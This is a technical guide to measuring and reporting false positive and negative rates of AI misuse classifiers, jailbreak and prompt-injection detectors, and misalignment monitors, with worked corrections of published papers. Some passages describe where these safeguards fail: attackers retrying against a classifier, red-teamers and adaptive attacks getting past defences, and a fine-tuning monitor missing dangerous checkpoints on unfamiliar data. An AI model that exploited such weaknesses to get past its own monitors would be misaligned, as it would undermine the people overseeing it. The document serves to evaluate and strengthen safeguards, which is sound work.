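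The relevant error rate is 5.5% if a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but 59% if a flag stops the agent. A much stricter threshold stopped only about one in twenty of these episodes, but it caught just 26% of the leaking episodes, whereas the original threshold had caught 82% of leaking calls. Raghav chose the stricter threshold to illustrate the trade-off, using the test episodes themselves, so the one-in-twenty rate was measured on the same data used to set the threshold, and on only about 50 episodes. When Raghav instead set a per-episode threshold on the probe's training episodes, it flagged 29% of the test episodes in which the agent came under pressure but never gave in.

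If a chatbot's classifier has a false positive rate of 1% per prompt and flags are independent, a user who sends 50 harmless prompts has about a 40% chance of at least one refusal. A developer who wants to suspend accounts or end conversations should therefore cap the false positive rate per account or per conversation. The developer can use the same rule to select the threshold, replacing the prompt's score with the highest score in each conversation.

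### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers who don't have live traffic yet can simulate a change of source if their prompts come from several datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested linear probes that detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training, so the chance that a random harmful prompt scored below a random benign one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

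Ordinary test sets did not reveal the problem. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets. A probe can do well on such data by recognising where a prompt came from, because many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely benign. If every prompt that looks like a company email is benign, the probe can learn to recognise company emails instead of attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt belonged to, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

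Part of the fall in AUC may come from the calculation, because Fomin pooled scores from probes trained on different data, and these may be on different scales, as with pooled cross-validation scores. But accuracy within individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points on the six with official test sets. The size of the fall depends on which datasets someone happened to collect, so leave-one-dataset-out results are better treated as a stress test than as a forecast for real traffic.

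If the classifier is frozen, the developer can test the threshold alone. Suppose the 2,000 benign prompts come from four sources of 500 each. The developer sets the threshold on three sources, allowing 15 flags among 1,500 prompts, then counts the flags in the fourth, and repeats this until each source has been held out once. If the four results were 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.0% and 5.0%, their average would be 1.7%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points because the sample here is four sources. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the Gate AI evaluation also used leave-one-dataset-out testing to check whether its threshold carries over to new data. Google DeepMind used a simpler method for its Gemini probes, drawing the validation and test prompts from different sources.

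In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for language models on both new training seeds and new datasets. The monitor is used during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. At regular checkpoints, the monitor uses the model's activations to predict what share of its answers would be misaligned.

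The researchers trained on four datasets with three seeds each. They set the threshold at 6% misaligned answers, guided by cross-validation that left out one seed at a time. This checks whether a result holds for another training run on the same data, but not whether it holds for new data, so they also tested the monitor on three datasets they hadn't used to train it or choose the threshold. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. On a fourth new dataset, it missed 6.2% and wrongly flagged 0.9%.

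These results are encouraging, but they cover few kinds of data. One of the three new datasets didn't make the models misbehave, so all 217 dangerous checkpoints came from the other two. Both consist of risky advice, as does one of the four training datasets. In a later check, Nghiem and colleagues added the new datasets to the training pool and then removed every harmful-advice dataset from it. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset about extreme sports, it missed 68%.

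The threshold also failed to carry over to another training method. The monitor had learned from checkpoints trained by updating a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all of the model's weights and kept the same threshold, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well and gave few false alarms, so checking only for false alarms would not have revealed the problem.

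### Attackers who respond to the classifier

Unlike most benign users, attackers choose their words to affect a misuse classifier, and they learn from each refusal. The developer's FNR of 20% is the share of misses among 300 existing prompts, whose writers may never have tried to get past this classifier. A bootstrap of those prompts produces only new mixtures of the same attacks, so its upper limit of roughly 25% doesn't account for other attacks, some of which the classifier might miss every time.

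A classifier with good recall can still fail to stop most attackers who keep trying. If the FNR stayed at 20% per attempt and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten versions of a prompt would have an 89% chance of at least one success, and could then reuse or share the version that worked.

When a developer upgrades a classifier, its error rate on old attacks may not hold for new ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a red-teaming programme that paid outsiders to attack an early version of a classifier. A sample of their prompts succeeded less often against an improved version, but the paper warns that this result may not be representative, because nobody wrote the prompts with that version in mind. Fomin treats a change of dataset and an attacker who adapts as separate problems, and cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences.

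Reusing test data can have little effect on whether a reported error rate holds for deployed traffic, while a new type of attack could matter far more. Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of pairs of classifiers and chose the weights on the same jailbreaks, about 7,000, that they used to measure success. For the best pair, equal weights did almost as well, so choosing the weights this way probably made the result look only slightly better than it should.

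New red teaming gives better evidence because people attack the current system and adapt to it, but the results depend on who takes part. For one system in that paper, nobody in the paid programme found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all the test questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The counts are also small. Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and one in 198,000 queries to the final system. Anthropic describes the final system's rate as the lowest of any technique it has evaluated. But if both systems were equally vulnerable and each query had the same independent chance of success, the final system would do this well or better about 15% of the time. The rate per query also depends on how skilled the attackers are and how much a success pays, so it isn't an FNR.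 A developer can remeasure the FPR every month by labelling a few hundred flags, but to re-estimate how well the classifier resists attack, they need people to try to beat the current version.

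## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A reader can correct many same-data error rates without seeing the classifier's scores if the report gives the counts and explains how the developer chose the threshold. Many reports leave out one or both. The developer in the running example can cover everything a reader needs in one paragraph, and a reader who knows what that paragraph should contain can often work out what a weaker report leaves out.

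### What to state

A report of a classifier's error rates should give:

- The selection rule, and whether the developer fixed it before seeing any results. "The lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of benign prompts" is enough, but "we tuned the threshold" is not.
- The data the rule used, with the number of benign and harmful items, so that a reader can tell which rate needs correcting.
- Anything else the developer chose on the same data, such as training settings, seeds or the wording of instructions, and how many options there were.
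- Counts as well as percentages, such as 20 of 2,000 and 60 of 300.
- The corrected or held-out rate, with an interval.
- How the developer looked for near-copies, how many separate groups the data contain, and whether each group stayed whole in every split.
- Where and when the developer collected the items, who labelled them, and whether the rates apply to prompts, conversations or accounts.

Label errors matter most when the FPR is low. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. In a check of 200 of its 1,472 difficult benign prompts, the first author judged that three were not clearly benign. A second annotator, who could not see the original labels, agreed on 199 of the 200. A label error rate of 1.5% hardly affects the paper's results, because a leading detector flagged about a third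 of one group of these prompts.

Even a smaller share of labelling errors would matter under a 1% cap on false positives. Suppose 20 of the developer's 2,000 benign prompts, or 1%, are actually attacks, and the classifier catches 16 of them. Those 16 use up most of the 20 permitted flags, so the threshold is set higher than necessary and the classifier misses more attacks. The developer can prevent this by having someone reread the highest-scoring benign prompts. That person should see them mixed with other prompts and without their scores, because it is tempting to relabel a borderline prompt in the classifier's favour.

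### Two model paragraphs

For the frozen classifier, the developer could write the following (the details about sources are invented):

> We finished training the classifier before collecting these data. The benign prompts are one request from each of 2,000 randomly chosen users of our chat service in October 2026. We set the threshold at the lowest value that flags at most 1% of them. We fixed that rule in advance and chose nothing else on these data. The threshold flags 20 benign prompts. Because we set it on the same prompts, we expect an FPR of 1.05% on new prompts from this source (95% range 0.65% to 1.54%). Eight contractors wrote 300 harmful prompts without access to the classifier, and we did not use them to set the threshold. The classifier misses 60 of these, an FNR of 20% (95% interval 15.5% to 24.5%). Two people labelled every prompt. We found no near-copies. All rates are per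 prompt. We have not tested attackers who can see the classifier's decisions.

In a table with no room for this, "expected FPR 1.05% (0.65–1.54%), threshold set on the same 2,000 prompts" is still much better than "FPR 1.0%".

If the developer also trained the classifier on these prompts, the paragraph has to describe a procedure:

> We used the same 2,300 prompts to train the classifier, choose among ten training settings and set the threshold. To estimate the error rates, we repeated all three steps within each round of five-fold nested cross-validation. The resulting classifiers flagged 24 of 2,000 benign prompts, or 1.2%, with 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8 flags in the five folds. An ordinary interval for this rate runs from 0.8% to 1.8% and is probably too narrow, because it ignores the variation from retraining. The classifiers missed 63 of 300 harmful prompts, or 21%. To get the 95% interval of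 15% to 27%, we repeated the whole procedure on 25 random 90/10 splits and applied the Nadeau–Bengio correction. We kept near-copies in the same fold, which put the harmful prompts into 280 groups of at most three. These rates are averages for our procedure. We ran it once more on all 2,300 prompts to build the classifier we ship, which we have not tested on separate prompts.

The developer would add the same sentences about sources and labels. The last sentence is the most likely to be left out, and a customer who has to know the shipped classifier's error rates needs it most.

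### What medical researchers have to report

Medical researchers have had checklists for this problem for years. *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015), from the EQUATOR Network, is a checklist for authors that more than 300 journals endorse. Item 12a covers the definition of each cut-off and the reason for it, "distinguishing prespecified from exploratory". Item 23 is a cross-tabulation of test results against patients' true condition. For a misuse classifier, that would be the numbers of harmful prompts caught and missed, and of harmless prompts flagged and cleared. Item 24 covers estimates of accuracy and their precision, such as 95% confidence intervals. A guardrail paper that followed just these three items would give readers most of what they need to correct its error rates.

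A study can follow STARD and still be unsound. For example, an author who writes "we chose the cut-off on the test data" has satisfied item 12a. The EQUATOR Network therefore advises against using STARD to judge a study's design and recommends an appraisal tool such as QUADAS-2 instead.

The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* is a checklist for people reviewing many studies of a test. One of its questions is "If a threshold was used, was it pre-specified?" A "no" signals possible bias, and reviewers should answer "unclear" only if the study doesn't give enough information. The background document for *QUADAS-2* (2022) explains that a threshold chosen to optimise accuracy will probably perform worse on new patients, and cites simulations by Leeflang and colleagues as evidence.

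A yes-or-no question can't show how large the bias is. The developer fixed a 1% cap in advance but not the threshold itself, so the strict answer is "no". A researcher who picked the best Youden index on 40 patients would also get a "no", though the researcher's recall could be about six points too high and the developer's bias is only 0.05 percentage points. The question also covers only the threshold, although choosing among several trained models can introduce much more optimism. Reviewers may add their own questions to QUADAS-2, and the most useful one for misuse classifiers would be whether the developer used the test items to choose anything else.

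The checklist's successor, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now assess each selected accuracy estimate separately. This approach suits misuse classifiers because a paper can report a sound FNR alongside an FPR that only restates the cap used to choose the threshold.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts STARD for AI with 18 new or modified items, developed with more than 240 experts and other stakeholders. The item on cut-offs still distinguishes prespecified cut-offs from exploratory ones. Authors also have to explain how they trained, validated and tested the system, with sample sizes, and whether their data resemble the population it will be used on. A guardrail developer could adopt these items almost unchanged.

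One completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has only "Methods; AI model development; paragraph 3" for the cut-off item, and the item on intended sample size is blank. The form records where to look for an answer, so a reader can't tell from it whether the authors fixed the cut-off in advance. A form for guardrails would be more useful if developers had to choose between "fixed in advance", "set on separate data" and "set on the test data".

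### Repairing a guardrail paper

Kezins and colleagues (May 2026) mainly set out to prove mathematically whether guard classifiers catch everything in a given region of their internal representations, and they report error rates as background. Like many guardrail papers, theirs gives percentages where a reader needs counts, but it states both selection rules and the number of texts in each class, which is enough to correct the rates.

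For example, the paper reports 86% recall and 93.48% precision for the BERT guard at its threshold of 0.48. There are 100 harmful texts, so the guard caught 86. Those 86 were 93.48% of the texts it flagged, so it flagged 86/0.9348 = 92 texts, six of them benign. It cleared the other 94 benign texts, so it was right about 180 of 200, which matches the paper's reported accuracy of 90%.

The next step is to work out which texts determined the threshold. Kezins and colleagues chose 0.48 by maximising the Youden index on all 200 texts, so both error rates were measured on the texts used to set the threshold. The measured index is 0.86 − 0.06 = 0.80. Yuan and colleagues found that, with this many texts and an index near 0.8, the index is overestimated by about 0.023, so a fairer figure for BERT is about 0.77 or 0.78. The ordinary standard error of the index is 0.042, so sampling error is a bigger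 concern than the bias from choosing the threshold on the same texts.

They set the other threshold, 0.13, at the lowest score of any harmful text, so the guard missed none of the 100. A guard with a true FNR of 3% would still have a 4.8% chance (0.97^100) of missing none of 100 independent harmful texts, so zero misses are compatible with a true FNR of up to about 3%. This threshold doesn't depend on the benign texts, so the FPR of 59% needs only an ordinary confidence interval.

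| BERT threshold | Published | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48, best Youden index | Recall 86%, precision 93% | FNR 14% (8% to 22%) and FPR 6% (2% to 13%), with the two rates together probably 2 to 3 points too favourable |
| 0.13, no harmful text missed | Recall 100%, precision 63% | Expected FNR 1%, and at most 3% with 95% confidence; FPR 59% (49% to 69%) |

The intervals in the first row don't correct for the choice of threshold.

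Kezins and colleagues write that no error bars apply because their results are deterministic. This is true of the mathematical proofs, which concern fixed classifiers and fixed regions, but error bars do apply to recall and precision, which would change with a different sample of 200 texts.

They also had the data to replace the zero with a much better estimate. They scored 10,000 harmful texts from the same dataset, none of which they had used to train the classifiers. The lowest score was 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.13), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.15) and 0.003 for Llama (threshold 0.80), so all three "zero-miss" thresholds miss some harmful texts. They report that several texts scored far below the thresholds but don't say how many. If BERT's true FNR is 1%, about 100 of the 10,000 would score below its threshold, and they could estimate the FNR from that count with a standard error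 of only 0.1 percentage points.

The missing count matters even more for Llama, which caught all 100 harmful test texts. Kezins and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Llama's representations of harmful texts, and it puts only 80% of them above the same threshold. If the true recall were 80%, the chance of catching all 100 would be about 2 in 10 billion. Either the fitted model is poor, which is likely because it ignores correlations between features, or the 100 test texts are much easier than the rest, and the missing count would show which explanation is right.

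### Repairing a report with a cap

A reported FPR is easier to correct when the developer set the threshold by capping the FPR. Suppose a developer reports an FPR of 0.5% and states that it chose the threshold to flag at most 0.5% of the same 1,000 benign prompts. Five prompts scored above the threshold, so the expected true FPR is 6/1,001, or 0.60%, and the 95% range is about 0.2% to 1.2%. A customer should plan for the possibility that the true rate is twice the published one.

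No one can calculate that range without the number of benign prompts, but the reported percentage implies a minimum for that number. An FPR of 0.5% requires at least roughly 200 prompts, since one flag among fewer would round to a higher percentage. If there were only 200, the expected true FPR would be 1.0% and the range would run from 0.1% to 2.8%. The numbers of benign and harmful prompts are usually the most useful information a reader can request from a developer, who can disclose them without revealing anything about the classifier.

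### Warning signs

Some features of a report should make a reader look for the selection rule:

- An FPR exactly equal to the cap. It probably comes from the prompts that set the threshold. A separate test set would rarely give exactly the same figure.
- A new threshold for each dataset, as in Gate AI's comparisons with its competitors. Users have only one threshold.
- Percentages without counts, especially 0% or 100%. Zero misses among 20 attacks are compatible with a true FNR of 14%.
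- A "held-out" set that the developer also used to choose a configuration, a checkpoint or a seed.
- A single threshold from a single training run. When Shire and Kim trained a detector based on the language model DeBERTa with five seeds, the best thresholds on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 on ordinary test data barely changed.

Shire and Kim avoid most of these problems. They set the threshold for each of their own detectors on 3,989 validation prompts and kept it fixed for every test set. They also put each original prompt and its paraphrases in the same part of the data, and state how many items in their extra test sets reuse text from the main one. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test prompts flagged about a third of 872 benign prompts on security-related topics from public collections. Choosing a new threshold for those prompts could have hidden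 this serious weakness.

Trying thresholds on the test data can be acceptable. Shire and Kim also tried every threshold on their test data and found none that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of those 872 prompts. At the most favourable thresholds, their three trained designs flagged between 23% and 28% on average. This kind of reuse favours the detector, so it is a concern when authors claim success rather than when they report failure.

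### A held-out set used more than once

*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026) is a good example of how to report a test set that is only partly separate. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into a language model's text so it can recognise the text later. A watermark detector's FPR is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags.

The researchers set thresholds for target false positive rates (FPRs) of 1% and 0.1% on 5,000 unwatermarked texts, then measured the FPR on another 5,000. The second set played no part in setting the thresholds, but it did influence the choice of watermark settings, because an AI agent was searching for the best settings and received results after each round that included the FPR on those texts. Many papers would describe the second set as held out without mentioning this influence.

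The measured rates were 0.88% to 1.14% for the 1% target and 0.08% to 0.18% for the 0.1% target. Aremu and colleagues give exact 95% intervals in the results table and describe them in the caption as "descriptive, not guarantees after adaptive selection". They add that an independent assessment would need a fresh set of unwatermarked texts.

The reuse probably did little harm here. The agent tried at most five settings for each type of request. If it had picked the lowest of five independent FPRs, the reported FPR would be too low by about 1.16 standard errors, or 0.16 percentage points for a 1% target. But it was mainly looking for settings that kept the text readable and made the watermark easy to detect, even after paraphrasing. Readers can calculate this only because the paper discloses the reuse and the number of rounds.

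A developer in the same position could write: "We set the threshold on other data but used these prompts to choose among five configurations, so the interval describes this sample and may be too favourable for new prompts."

Aremu and colleagues also report a target they missed. They wanted the detector to flag at least half of the watermarked texts after paraphrasing, but on requests prone to misuse it flagged only 14% to 17%. They measured those rates on test prompts that the agent never saw, and counted technical failures as misses. They label that configuration "best-effort" and record the unmet target next to it.

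### What developers disclose

Shire and Kim point out that the model cards (the developers' own documentation) for two widely available prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI's and DeBERTa-PI, give results on private test sets. Outsiders can't verify those results or tell whether the test sets have changed. Shire and Kim publish their own test data with checksums, short codes calculated from each file that reveal any later change. But a checksum can't show how often developers looked at the test results before choosing a threshold.

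Anthropic announced that it had cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, but users can't tell from this relative figure alone how often a harmless question still goes to the weaker model. The same cut could take an FPR from 10% to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%.

Research papers from the large laboratories can be much more informative. Anthropic's paper on its second generation of jailbreak classifiers and Google DeepMind's paper on probes for Gemini both explain which data the researchers used to set thresholds and which they used to measure the results. A customer could reasonably ask for the same details, with counts and intervals, in a product's safety documents.
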